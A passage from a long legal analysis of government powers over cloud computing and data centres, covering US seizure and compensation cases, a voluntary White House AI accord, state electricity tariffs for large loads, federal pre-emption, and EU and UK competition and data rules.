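An owner stays in charge of its machines under a priority order, but when President Truman seized the steel mills, his Secretary of Commerce could set the terms of employment. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Supreme Court that the seizure amounted to lawmaking, which the Constitution assigns to Congress.

Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence. He reasoned that a president's power depends on how it relates to the power of Congress, and he described three situations:

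- The president acts with the express or implied authorisation of Congress. His power is then at its greatest.
- Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president must rely on his own constitutional authority, in a "zone of twilight" where the outcome may depend on events.
- The president acts against the will of Congress. He can succeed only if the Constitution gives him the power and prevents Congress from controlling it.

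Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group. Congress had refused in 1947 to grant a general power to seize plants in labour disputes, and it had passed narrower seizure laws whose conditions Truman had not met.

A proper priority order for cloud capacity belongs in the first group. If foreign hackers took over a data centre and officials disconnected it for a few hours without a statute covering the situation, a court might place their action in the second group. Seizing a cluster because the owner rejected the Pentagon's terms would probably belong in the third. The original Defense Production Act let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. The government could argue that Congress has merely been silent since then, and cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Court treated Congress's long acceptance of such settlements as support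 for a president's settlement of claims against Iran. Congress has no comparable history of accepting peacetime seizures of private plants.

Some narrower powers remain. A 1948 statute lets the president order articles or materials for the armed forces and take over a plant whose owner refuses to supply them at a reasonable price. A chip factory in Arizona fits this wording better than a data centre, because a data centre sells a service. Another law lets the president take control of wire communication facilities during a war or threat of war. It might cover a cloud provider's network cables, but it is less clear that it covers the servers.

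### Payment for a seized business

A lawful seizure still requires compensation. In 1943 the government took over most of the country's coal mines to prevent a strike, including one in Tennessee owned by the Pewee Coal Company. It left the managers in place, told them to fly the American flag and ran the mine for more than five months. The government later argued that this was not a taking of property. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court disagreed and, by five votes to four, upheld an award of $2,241.26 for losses caused by a wage increase that the government had approved.

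The majority did not agree on a general rule. Black and three colleagues thought that a government that takes over a business must bear the operating losses, as a private owner would. Justice Stanley Reed, who supplied the fifth vote, would have made the government pay only for losses caused by its own operation of the business. If the government seized a cluster that was already losing money, the provider would bear much of that loss under Reed's approach.

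The provider would normally also seek the cluster's rental value, and it might recover for lost customers. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Court held that the owner of an Omaha laundry, which the Army had taken over for more than three years, could claim for any loss in the value of its delivery routes. A cloud provider whose customers had moved to Google during a seizure could make a similar claim.

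An unlawful seizure is riskier for the owner than a lawful one, because the government may not owe compensation for acts its officials had no authority to take. A provider that doubted a seizure was lawful would do better to seek an immediate injunction, as the steel companies did.

### The White House Accord

Governments can also ask companies for promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the companies promised to monitor their models for dangers such as hacking and biological threats, form internal teams to check their controls, hire an independent auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the work.

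Microsoft and Amazon, the two largest cloud providers, did not sign. The commitments concern companies that train and deploy AI models, and none requires data centre owners to check their customers, share capacity or limit prices. Nvidia, which signed, has therefore not committed to controlling who buys its chips.

The accord is voluntary, and its text mentions legislation only as a possibility "over time". A court probably would not treat it as a contract, because the government promised the companies little or nothing in return. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the six companies agreed to have their safety teams and auditors in place by 31 December. The deadline makes a broken promise easier to identify but does not create a penalty for it.

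Other laws could give the pledge some force. If a company falsely told customers that an auditor had checked its controls, the Federal Trade Commission could pursue it for deception. Investors could sue over a false statement that affected the share price. Both claims would depend on the company's public statements, so either would be much harder to bring against a company that openly withdrew from the accord.

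Officials can also pressure companies through contracts and licences. A company that signs a deal to stay on good terms with the administration has little reason to sue, as with Nvidia's payments for permission to sell to China. The appeals court's ruling on Anthropic makes that pressure more credible, though Judge Lin's ruling limits how far officials may punish a company that criticises them.

The signatories also plan to meet regularly to set standards, which creates an antitrust risk for competitors. Plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged agreement to "pace" AI development. The Defense Production Act protects voluntary agreements that officials supervise under set procedures, and Trump invoked that provision for munitions makers in June, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. The government could use the same provision to organise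 AI safety standards.

Government purchasing is the most direct way to create an enforceable duty. If an agency wrote the audit requirement into a cloud contract, it could withhold payment or end the contract when the supplier failed to comply. Microsoft would also have to accept the clause to get the contract.

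## State and local rules and their conflict with federal power

States and towns have written most of the binding rules on where data centres may go and what they pay for power. In 2025 lawmakers in all 50 states considered 238 data-centre bills and enacted more than 40, according to MultiState (2025). In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, Bernard (2026) counted 473 bills in the 2026 legislatures, including Congress and state sessions that began in early 2025, so the two years' totals partly overlap. By the end of July legislatures had enacted or adopted 47 of the 473, none in Congress. Sixteen of those imposed new regulations on data centres and nine cut back existing incentives. ION Analytics, using a narrower count in *Data center moratorium threats, incentive pullbacks, energy costs* (2026), found about 200 bills and 30 new laws.

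Maine nearly adopted the first statewide data centre moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the 18-month pause in April (Casper, 2026, *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*). In June New York's legislature voted for a one-year halt on permits for data centres drawing more than 20 megawatts. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign the bill and instead signed a narrower executive order on 14 July, which Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation* describes as the first statewide moratorium on new data centres. The order lasts one year (Long and Webb, 2026, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*).

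On 3 November, voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Ballotpedia figures that Giella cites. They approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped projects go ahead. A developer can still argue, as one did in Hill County, Texas, that state law gives the local government no power to impose such limits.

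### Separate electricity rates for very large users

States influence data centres most through their regulation of electricity. CSMaP's *The Hidden Regulators* explains that a state utility commission regulates the power company, not the data centre. But a data centre that wants power from a regulated utility has to accept the terms the commission approves.

A commission first works out how much revenue the utility may collect, using the kind of formula in *Hope*, and then sets rates by dividing that amount among classes of customers such as households, shops and factories. Under the principle of cost causation, each class pays the costs it creates. A 2026 Idaho law, set out in the Idaho Legislature's *New large load and ratepayer protection*, applies this principle to new loads of 50 megawatts or more. These customers must pay their full cost of service, including their share of any power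 plants and lines that the utility would not need "but for" the new load.

The principle is harder to apply to shared equipment. *How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment* (Glosser, 2026) gives the example of a utility that builds more generation than a data centre will use because it must keep spare capacity in reserve, and someone has to pay for the excess. The data centre may also shrink or never open after the utility has built for it, leaving other customers to pay.

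Oregon's POWER Act of 2025 deals with both problems. It covers computing facilities that can use 20 megawatts or more, and it requires the state commission to put them in their own class with their own rates. Each must sign a contract of at least ten years and pay a minimum amount however little power it uses. Oregon Public Utility Commission's *Order No. 26-154* (2026) applied the law to Portland General Electric, the utility that serves the Portland area, with these terms:

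- The customer pays for at least 90 per cent of the transmission and generation capacity in its contract.
- It pays the whole cost of expanding the local distribution system to serve it.
- It pays penalties for exceeding its contracted demand, and a fee if it leaves early.
- It waits in a queue until the utility has enough emissions-free generation to serve it.
- If it has 100 megawatts or more of capacity, it pays an extra cent per kilowatt-hour.

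A data centre that contracted for 100 megawatts and used only 50 would therefore pay capacity charges on 90 megawatts. If it used 80 megawatts on average, the extra cent would cost it about $7m a year. The new rates took effect on 8 July. Data centres' rates rose by an average of 29 per cent and households' fell by 1.3 per cent, or about $1.91 a month for a typical home, according to the Oregon Public Utility Commission's *PUC approves PGE rate updates resulting in higher bills for data centers*.

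A data centre cannot challenge such rates as confiscatory, because that rule protects the company selling the power. As a customer, it would have to argue that the rates are unreasonable or discriminate against it. Oregon defines the new class by industry as well as size, so it does not include a steel mill that draws 20 megawatts. Courts would apply rational-basis review to an equal protection claim based on that distinction. WilmerHale's *State Regulation of Data Centers* predicts that courts will uphold most rate differences based on the cost of service. Amazon and the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, also signed the settlement that created the framework for the new class.

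The extra cent is easier to criticise than the capacity charges. The commission justified it by pointing to the indirect costs that very large users impose on everyone else, but the money will go to energy efficiency and help for vulnerable customers. A challenger could argue that this is a social programme paid for by one industry. The commission's answer would depend on disputed evidence about those indirect costs. WilmerHale cites an industry-funded analysis finding that large data centres may cover their full costs and even lower other customers' rates.

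Many other states are adopting similar terms. By March 2026 the Smart Electric Power Alliance, a research group, had counted 77 special tariffs for large users, in force or pending, across 36 states, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NARUC's Tony Clark Guards State Rate Authority* (2026). In Ohio, new data centres above 25 megawatts that buy from the utility AEP must pay for at least 85 per cent of their subscribed capacity for up to 12 years.

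### Where federal electricity law takes over

In 1927 the Supreme Court held that Rhode Island could not raise the price a local utility charged for power it sold to a company in Attleboro, Massachusetts. No federal agency could set that price either. Congress filled the gap with the Federal Power Act of 1935. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) now regulates wholesale sales and transmission between states. States still regulate retail sales, local distribution and power plants.

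A state can intrude on federal authority over wholesale electricity rates even when it is using its own power to promote new generation. Maryland wanted a new gas-fired plant, so it guaranteed the plant's owner a fixed price for capacity sold in a federally supervised auction, regardless of the auction price. In *Hughes v. Talen Energy* (2016), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the Federal Power Act pre-empted the scheme. Maryland could encourage new plants, but not by replacing a wholesale rate approved by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). A state that wanted more power for data centres could therefore subsidise a plant directly, as long as the subsidy was not tied to the plant's auction sales. States must also let utilities recover wholesale costs that FERC has approved, though they can decide how to divide those costs between data centres and households.

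Connecting a very large electricity user to the interstate grid involves both federal and state governments. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary asked FERC to consider federal rules for loads above 20 megawatts, according to POWER magazine's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules* (2026). On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered each of the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify its existing terms for large users or propose new ones. It did not issue a single national rule. FERC claimed exclusive authority over interstate transmission service for these users, including the studies that determine which upgrades they need. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026), FERC left the states to regulate the terms of retail sales, which companies may make those sales, and the siting and construction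 of the projects.

FERC soon enforced that division against PJM, the country's largest grid operator. PJM wanted to cut power to large users that had not arranged matching new generation. On 9 October, FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland (2026), *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*.

By 1 December all six operators had filed proposals, which Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) compares. PJM would let some large users connect sooner if they could reduce their demand within five minutes of an instruction. A first failure to do so would suspend the service for 120 days, and a second would end it. The Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the Great Plains, would cap the upgrade costs shared by customers across its region at $500,000 per megawatt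 or $25m, whichever is less. If a 500-megawatt data centre needed $100m of upgrades, customers across the region would share $25m and the data centre would pay the other $75m. New England's operator would require large users that want firm service to bring new power supply, and that proposal could meet the same objection as PJM's rejected plan.

Congress could change the division of power between the states and the federal government. One House bill would give FERC sole authority over retail rates for most data centres above 50 megawatts. In September the House passed a much milder bill by 417 votes to 3, which would only make states consider full-cost rates for loads above 100 megawatts. Senate Democrats blocked it.

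### What an executive order can do without Congress

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. Congress can pre-empt state rules by stating this in a statute, by regulating a field so completely that it leaves states no room, or by passing a law that conflicts with a state rule. A federal regulation can also pre-empt state rules if Congress gave the agency power to issue it.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. It directed the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws and withhold some broadband money from states that have them. It also directed the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state disclosure rules. The order could not strike down any state law by itself.

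Two Supreme Court decisions limit the executive branch's power to override state law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), President George W. Bush had told state courts to reconsider the cases of Mexican prisoners after an international court ruled for them. Texas refused, and the justices held that the president's memorandum did not bind the state. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Court allowed Kansas to prosecute immigrants who had used other people's Social Security numbers to get jobs. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that federal laws, not the enforcement priorities of federal officials, displace state laws.

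The task force therefore needs an existing federal statute, a valid regulation or the Constitution to win a case. The FCC would have trouble issuing such a regulation. In 2025 its chairman, Brendan Carr, cited a section of the Telecommunications Act that bars states from prohibiting telecommunications services. But the cloud is probably an information service, so the ruling on New York's broadband law would count against the agency. WilmerHale suggests the section may cover "carrier hotels", buildings where networks connect and pass on data unchanged.

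Congress can attach conditions to federal grants if they are clear and related to the grant's purpose, but an agency can impose only those Congress has authorised. In 2018 a federal appeals court in California blocked an order to cut off grants to cities that declined to help with deportations, because Congress had not approved that condition.

The president has more power to override state laws that affect foreign affairs. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Court struck down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance policies because it interfered with agreements the president had made with European governments. A state ban on foreign-owned data centres, which Florida has considered, could be challenged on the same ground, unlike a rule about noise or electricity.

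The December order also treats computing infrastructure differently from other AI policy. It directed the president's advisers to draft a law pre-empting state AI rules, but not to propose pre-empting otherwise lawful state rules on computing and data-centre infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. Separate orders have sped up federal permits for data centres, but MultiState notes that these do not override state authority over land use, zoning or utilities.

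Congress could pre-empt such rules, but only by regulating private companies or giving them rights, such as a right to build on certain sites. Under *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), which concerned a federal ban on new state laws allowing sports betting, Congress cannot order a state legislature not to pass a law.

### State rules on cloud services used nationwide

Courts have long inferred from Congress's power over interstate commerce that states may not discriminate against interstate trade, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause. The Justice Department's task force or a cloud provider could use it to challenge a state law without relying on a federal statute.

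A law that favours local businesses over out-of-state competitors is almost always invalid. In *Dean Milk v. Madison* (1951), the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin city's ban on milk pasteurised more than about five miles away. A state law requiring cloud providers to process residents' data in local data centres would probably fail for the same reason. In *New England Power v. New Hampshire* (1982), the Court stopped New Hampshire from reserving the benefit of cheap hydroelectric power for its residents, so a state could not safely offer lower electricity rates only to data centres that served local customers.

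A state law does not discriminate against interstate commerce merely because most of the companies it affects come from elsewhere. Maryland once barred oil refiners from running petrol stations, when every refiner was based in another state. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Exxon v. Maryland* (1978) because out-of-state companies that did not refine oil could still compete. The same reasoning would apply if Amazon, Microsoft and Google challenged a state limit on all large data centres.

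A state law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike can still fail under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a melon grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state so that their boxes would name Arizona as the source. The company already packed them 31 miles away in California and would have had to spend about $200,000 on a new plant. Under the Court's balancing test, a neutral law with a legitimate local purpose stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The Court held that Arizona's interest in its growers' reputation did not justify the cost to the company.

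*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made this test harder to use. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Californians eat about 13 per cent of the country's pork and import nearly all of it, so most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. The producers argued that a state may not control business elsewhere. All nine justices rejected the idea that practical effects outside the state nearly always make a neutral law invalid.

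The producers lost five to four on the balance of burdens and benefits, but the majority split over the reasons. Justice Neil Gorsuch and three others thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden on interstate commerce. Gorsuch, Justice Clarence Thomas and Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought that judges have no way to weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty. Barrett and the four dissenters, a majority of the Court, accepted that the producers had alleged a substantial burden.

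Suppose Ohio required every cloud provider with customers there to let them move their data out free of charge. After *Ross*, a provider probably could not defeat the law just by arguing that a separate billing system for Ohio is impractical and that the state is therefore setting national policy. The pork producers lost with a similar argument, even though a cut of meat may pass through several companies before anyone knows where it will be sold. A cloud provider can more easily confine the rule to one state because it knows its customers' billing addresses. Because the law's benefit is economic, a judge could weigh it against the provider's costs more readily than in *Ross*, but those costs would have to harm interstate trade as a whole, not just one company's profits.

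The provider's case would be stronger if states made incompatible demands. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards while Arkansas required straight ones, so drivers had to stop and change them at the border. The Court struck down the Illinois rule. In *Ross*, Gorsuch described such cases as mostly about vehicles and other means of transport. A provider would argue that its network is a means of transport for data. A court would have good reason to consider that argument seriously if one state ordered providers to keep customer logs for two years and another ordered them to delete the same logs after one.

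A state would also risk a legal challenge if it regulated transactions with no connection to its territory, for instance by requiring a provider to verify the identity of every customer in the country. *Ross* did not rule out challenges to laws that directly regulate transactions between parties outside the state. The state could avoid most of that risk by limiting the duty to customers or data centres within its borders.

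### States that restrict their own power over computing

Montana limited its own regulators with its Right to Compute Act of 2025. Under the act, government restrictions on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest, a standard close to strict scrutiny. The act lists some interests that count as compelling, including preventing fraud and stopping nuisances caused by data-centre buildings.

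The act binds state agencies, counties and cities. It does not bind the federal government, whose laws override it, or private companies, so a cloud provider can still refuse a customer. If a Montana county banned all data centres above 25 megawatts because of noise, the owner of one could argue that a decibel limit would be a less restrictive way to solve the problem. The county would then have to explain why a decibel limit would not work. A special electricity tariff would be harder to challenge, because a court might find that a higher price does not restrict anyone's ability to use a computer.

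The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for conservative state legislators, has published its own version, and Ohio legislators introduced a similar bill in 2025. In Ohio, such a law might not help a company facing a local ban like Trenton's. The state's constitution gives cities their own regulatory powers, subject to the state's general laws. Under the Ohio Supreme Court's decision in *Canton v. State* (2002), a statute is not a general law if it only limits what cities may do and sets no rule for citizens.

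Montana's act also cannot bind the state's legislature. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810) that a legislature can repeal any act that an earlier one had the power to pass, although it cannot freely undo rights already acquired under that act. Montana's legislature next meets in January 2027 and could repeal the act by an ordinary majority with the governor's signature. It could also keep the act and pass a data-centre moratorium, which a court would normally apply over the act because it is newer and more specific.

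A constitutional amendment would last longer than a statute. New Hampshire legislators proposed one in 2025. It would need approval from three-fifths of each house and two-thirds of voters, and repealing it would require the same majorities.

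## Limits in European Union and British law

The European Union, like the US federal government, has only the powers its founding texts give it, whereas an American state can restrict data centres under its general police power. Every EU rule needs a legal basis in the treaties between the member countries. It must also respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects the freedom to conduct a business (Article 16) and property (Article 17). The Court of Justice of the EU can annul a rule that fails either requirement. Britain left the EU in 2020, and its courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament.

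### Treaty powers and proportionality

Most EU rules on computing rest on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws to improve its internal market but gives it no general power to regulate business. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a directive that banned nearly all tobacco advertising, partly because banning it on posters, parasols and ashtrays did not help trade across borders.

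A rule within the EU's powers may still restrict a Charter right. Article 52 allows this if:

1. a law provides for the restriction;
2. the restriction leaves the essence of the right intact;
3. it serves a legitimate public aim and is suitable for achieving it;
4. no less onerous measure would achieve the aim as well;
5. the harm it causes is not out of proportion to the aim.

An EU judge reviewing an economic law must ask whether a milder rule could have worked, which an American judge would not ask about an ordinary economic law. But EU judges give legislators wide discretion over complex economic choices and seldom overrule them unless a measure is plainly unsuitable. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights binds member countries only when they apply EU law, so a town's ban on data centres would often raise questions only under the national constitution and the European Convention on Human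 Rights.

### The cap on roaming charges

In 2007 the EU capped the price of mobile calls made abroad. The caps covered both the wholesale price, which the caller's network pays to the foreign network, and the retail price, which the caller pays. Vodafone and three other operators challenged the caps in the High Court in London, which referred the case to the European Court of Justice.

The Court of Justice of the EU upheld both caps in *Vodafone* (C-58/08), as it stated in *The Roaming Regulation is valid* (2010). The judges found that the EU had a legal basis to act first because national governments were under pressure to act and would probably have cut retail prices in different ways without touching wholesale charges. In *Keep on roaming*, Stanley called the result "predictable but welcome".

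The operators' argument about proportionality was stronger, because capping retail prices is more intrusive than capping wholesale ones. But the average roaming call cost €1.15 a minute, more than five times the actual cost of the wholesale service. Few customers chose a phone company for its roaming prices, so a wholesale cap alone might not have lowered anyone's bill. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had also studied the alternatives. The judges stressed that the cap was exceptional and would expire, but legislators have kept renewing the roaming rules, which now run until 2032.

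An EU cap on the price of a chip-hour would be harder to defend than the cap on mobile roaming charges. No member country appears close to capping cloud prices, so the EU would have to identify some other obstacle to trade. AI developers also compare rental prices closely, unlike most people who make calls abroad. Providers would argue that the EU's new rules on switching cloud providers are a milder remedy, and the Commission would need evidence that those rules had failed.

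### Football extracts and payment at cost

EU law requires a broadcaster with exclusive rights to a major event to let competitors use short extracts in their news programmes, and to charge them no more than the extra cost of providing access. Sky Österreich had bought the Austrian rights to Europa League football and was charging the public broadcaster, ORF, €700 a minute for extracts. After Austria applied the EU rule, its regulator reduced the payment to zero because letting ORF use the satellite signal cost Sky nothing extra.

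Sky argued that this violated both its property and its freedom to conduct a business. The Court of Justice of the EU rejected the property claim in *Sky Osterreich v ORF* (2013). Exclusive rights have a value that Article 17 can protect, but Sky had bought its rights in August 2009, some twenty months after the EU rule came into force, so it had never acquired a right to charge more than cost.

The rule interfered with Article 16, which covers the freedom to choose customers and set prices, but the judges upheld it. Sky could still show the matches and sell its rights, and a higher fee might have kept poorer broadcasters from reporting the news. Broadcasters could show extracts of no more than 90 seconds and could not use them for entertainment. Future buyers of exclusive rights could also offer less for them. The German and Austrian constitutional courts had earlier found free access disproportionate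 under their national law.

Cloud providers would have a stronger case against a law that forced them to share chips at cost than Sky had against the football rule. ORF could use the signal without interrupting Sky's viewers, but a provider with a full cluster would have to remove one customer to serve another, so the "extra cost" arguably includes the lost revenue. The public's access to news also has special weight under the Charter, and cheaper computing for start-ups would probably have less.

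The date a company bought its chips would also matter. Solicitors Journal's *Defining possession in the European Court of Justice* distinguishes between limits that are part of a right from the beginning and later restrictions on its use. A company that bought its chips before the access law could invoke Article 17, but would not necessarily receive compensation. The article guarantees compensation for loss of possessions, while a law that only regulates their use must be necessary in the general interest.

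Businesses do sometimes win under Article 16. A Belgian court had ordered the internet provider Scarlet to filter all its customers' traffic for pirated music, indefinitely and at its own expense. In *Scarlet Extended* (2011), the Court of Justice held that EU law, read with the Charter, ruled out such an order. It found that the order violated Scarlet's freedom to conduct a business and might also infringe its customers' rights to data protection and information. The court reached the same result the next year for Netlog, a company that hosted its users' files. A duty to inspect every cloud customer's work would face the same objection. In the United States, the provider's expense would carry little legal weight, and the main objection would be based on the Fourth Amendment.

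### Switching providers under the Data Act

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers a right to leave their provider. The provider may require no more than two months' notice. It must then normally complete the transfer within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unworkable. The customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. A provider of basic computing infrastructure must also take reasonable steps to help the customer get comparable results from the new service, but it does not have to disclose trade secrets or develop new technology.

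Since January 2024, providers have been able to charge a departing customer only what the switch costs the provider. From 12 January 2027 they may not charge for switching at all, including for moving data out. They may still charge a customer who uses two clouds at once for the cost of sending data between them, and a customer who ends a fixed-term contract early may still owe a penalty. A laboratory that has promised to spend €100m over three years may therefore owe a penalty for leaving early, even though moving its data out is free.

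*Sky Österreich* does not quite settle whether the ban on switching charges is lawful. Sky could recover its extra costs, which were zero, whereas the ban prevents a cloud provider from charging for the bandwidth it pays for when a customer moves a large data set. A provider that challenged the ban would still probably lose, because it can spread the expense across its ordinary prices, it had three years to prepare, and even a fee limited to cost could discourage customers with a lot of data from leaving.

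### Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers

The Digital Markets Act puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. A platform normally qualifies by meeting size thresholds, which include 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. These thresholds suit app stores better than cloud services, and neither Amazon Web Services nor Microsoft's Azure meets them. But the Commission can investigate and designate a service that falls below the thresholds, as it did with Apple's iPad operating system in 2024.

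In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. On 25 June 2026 it reached the preliminary view that both companies should be gatekeepers. The Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) cites their investment, the high cost of switching, and AI tools and partnerships that now influence which cloud customers choose. The two hold about 30 and 25 per cent of the European market, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*. Amazon says the market is competitive and the Data Act already covers compatibility between clouds.

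As of early December, the Commission had not announced a final decision. CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* quotes two unnamed sources who expected the decision within weeks and said it would add new conditions to the existing duties. The companies would then have six months to comply. The act allows fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, but penalties so far have been much smaller. The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny under EU's tech* lists fines of €500m for Apple, €200m for Meta and a total of €890m for Google.

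Designating a cloud provider as a gatekeeper would not by itself entitle a start-up to chips. A gatekeeper may not obstruct switching or use its business customers' private data to compete with them, but the act's duty to offer fair and non-discriminatory access covers only app stores, search engines and social networks. The Commission can extend a duty from one kind of service to another after an investigation. In a third inquiry, also opened in November 2025, it is examining whether the present duties suit the cloud, which matters more to a developer who cannot get capacity than designation does.

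### When an open platform must admit a competitor

EU competition law can also force a dominant company to deal with others. The traditional test comes from *Bronner* (1998), in which a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice held that a refusal is unlawful only if access is indispensable, the refusal would probably eliminate all competition from the firm that asked, and the refusal has no objective justification. The newspaper lost because it could use the post or sell through shops.

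*Android Auto* (C-233/23, 2025) limited that test. Google's Android Auto lets drivers use phone apps on a car's screen. In 2018 the energy company Enel X asked Google to make it work with JuicePass, an app for finding and booking charging points. Google refused, citing security and the work of building a template for that type of app. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102m.

The judges held that Enel X did not have to show that Android Auto was indispensable. That requirement, from *Bronner*, applies to a facility that a company built for its own business, but Google had designed its platform for other companies' apps too. A refusal could therefore be an abuse even if access would only make the app more attractive to consumers. Google could refuse if the change was technically impossible or would endanger the platform's security. Otherwise it had to build the template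 within a reasonable time and could ask for a fair contribution to the cost.

Cloud providers build their infrastructure for outside customers to use, so a customer has a stronger claim under *Android Auto* than under the American essential-facilities doctrine. The customer must still prove dominance, which EU authorities seldom find below a 40 per cent market share. A dominant provider that refused to list a competitor's model in its AI catalogue would be in much the same position as Google was in that case. A provider that refused a customer scarce chips could still argue that the chips were already in use. Meta could cite *Bronner* to defend refusing access to clusters that it built only for itself.

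### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The EU also wants more computing capacity under European control. Three American companies hold over 70 per cent of the EU cloud market, and European providers' share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022, according to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposed law published on 3 June. The proposal is meant to triple data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Member countries would designate zones where developers could get permits faster.

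It would also rate cloud services at four levels of independence from foreign control. Public bodies would have to buy services rated at least level 1, and a higher level for work that affects public order. A service controlled from outside the EU could reach level 3 only if the EU had recognised its home country as offering sufficient assurances. Private companies could assess their own needs but would not have to.

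The Commission relies on Article 114 to harmonise national laws and on a second article, which does not allow harmonisation, to support industry. Its discussion of fundamental rights mentions data protection but not Articles 16 or 17. Article 17 would do little for an American provider that lost public contracts, because *Sky Österreich* excludes "mere commercial interests or opportunities" from its protection. The provider would do better to argue that the ratings discriminate against it. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that objection from several groups, most based outside the EU.

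Irion and Warso (2026) make the opposite criticism in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*. They think the public-order threshold is so high that most public bodies could keep their current suppliers.

On 11 November the two members of the European Parliament in charge of the bill presented a draft report, which is not yet Parliament's position (Matheson, *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act*, 2026). It would make private operators in critical sectors assess whether particular activities need level 2, 3 or 4, according to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*. This would raise a more serious Article 16 issue than the original proposal, because a government restricts freedom of contract more when it sets terms for a hospital group or a power company than when it sets terms for its own purchases.

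### Conduct rules in Britain

Under a 2024 act, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity. The company must be large, with substantial and entrenched market power and a strategically significant position. The CMA may then impose conduct requirements, such as a duty to trade on fair and reasonable terms or a ban on favouring its own products, but each requirement must be proportionate. If a company breaks a requirement on fair payment and the dispute remains unresolved, the CMA can ask both sides for a final offer and choose one, which lets it settle a price without calculating a rate base.

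In July 2025, a CMA inquiry recommended that the CMA consider designating Amazon and Microsoft for cloud services. In March 2026, the CMA decided to seek voluntary changes instead, as Macfarlanes' *Windows Of Opportunity* (2026) explains. Both companies have since dropped data-transfer fees for customers who switch and begun connecting their data centres with rivals', starting with Google's, according to The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft's business software grip*. The CMA says more remains to be done and could still open a formal cloud investigation.

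On 16 October the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft for a group of products that includes Windows, Office and its server software. Macfarlanes notes that the CMA would treat the cloud as an "adjacent activity", so it could regulate the terms on which customers run Microsoft software in other companies' clouds. Amazon's cloud would remain outside the regime. The final decision is due by 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026).

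### Property under the European Convention

Britain is still a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, which is separate from the EU and has its own court in Strasbourg. Its First Protocol protects "possessions", a term that covers a company's chips and buildings. Judges ask whether the state has struck a fair balance between the owner's interests and the public's. In *Sporrong and Lönnroth v. Sweden* (1982), Stockholm had barred construction on two properties for 25 and 12 years while it considered expropriating them. The owners could not seek compensation or have the period shortened, and the court found a violation. A one-year moratorium on data centres would be far easier to defend.

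British judges can quash a CMA decision that violates these rights. If an act of Parliament does so, they can only declare the act incompatible with the Convention, and it stays in force until ministers or Parliament change it.

### Price caps and forced access compared

EU law requires more justification for price caps than United States law does. Congress could cap the price of a chip-hour without evidence that the market had failed, and a company's main remaining defence would be the constitutional minimum for regulated rates. The EU would need a treaty basis and a record showing why milder measures were not enough. The UK Parliament needs neither under domestic law, though the European Court of Human Rights can still find a breach of the European Convention on Human Rights.

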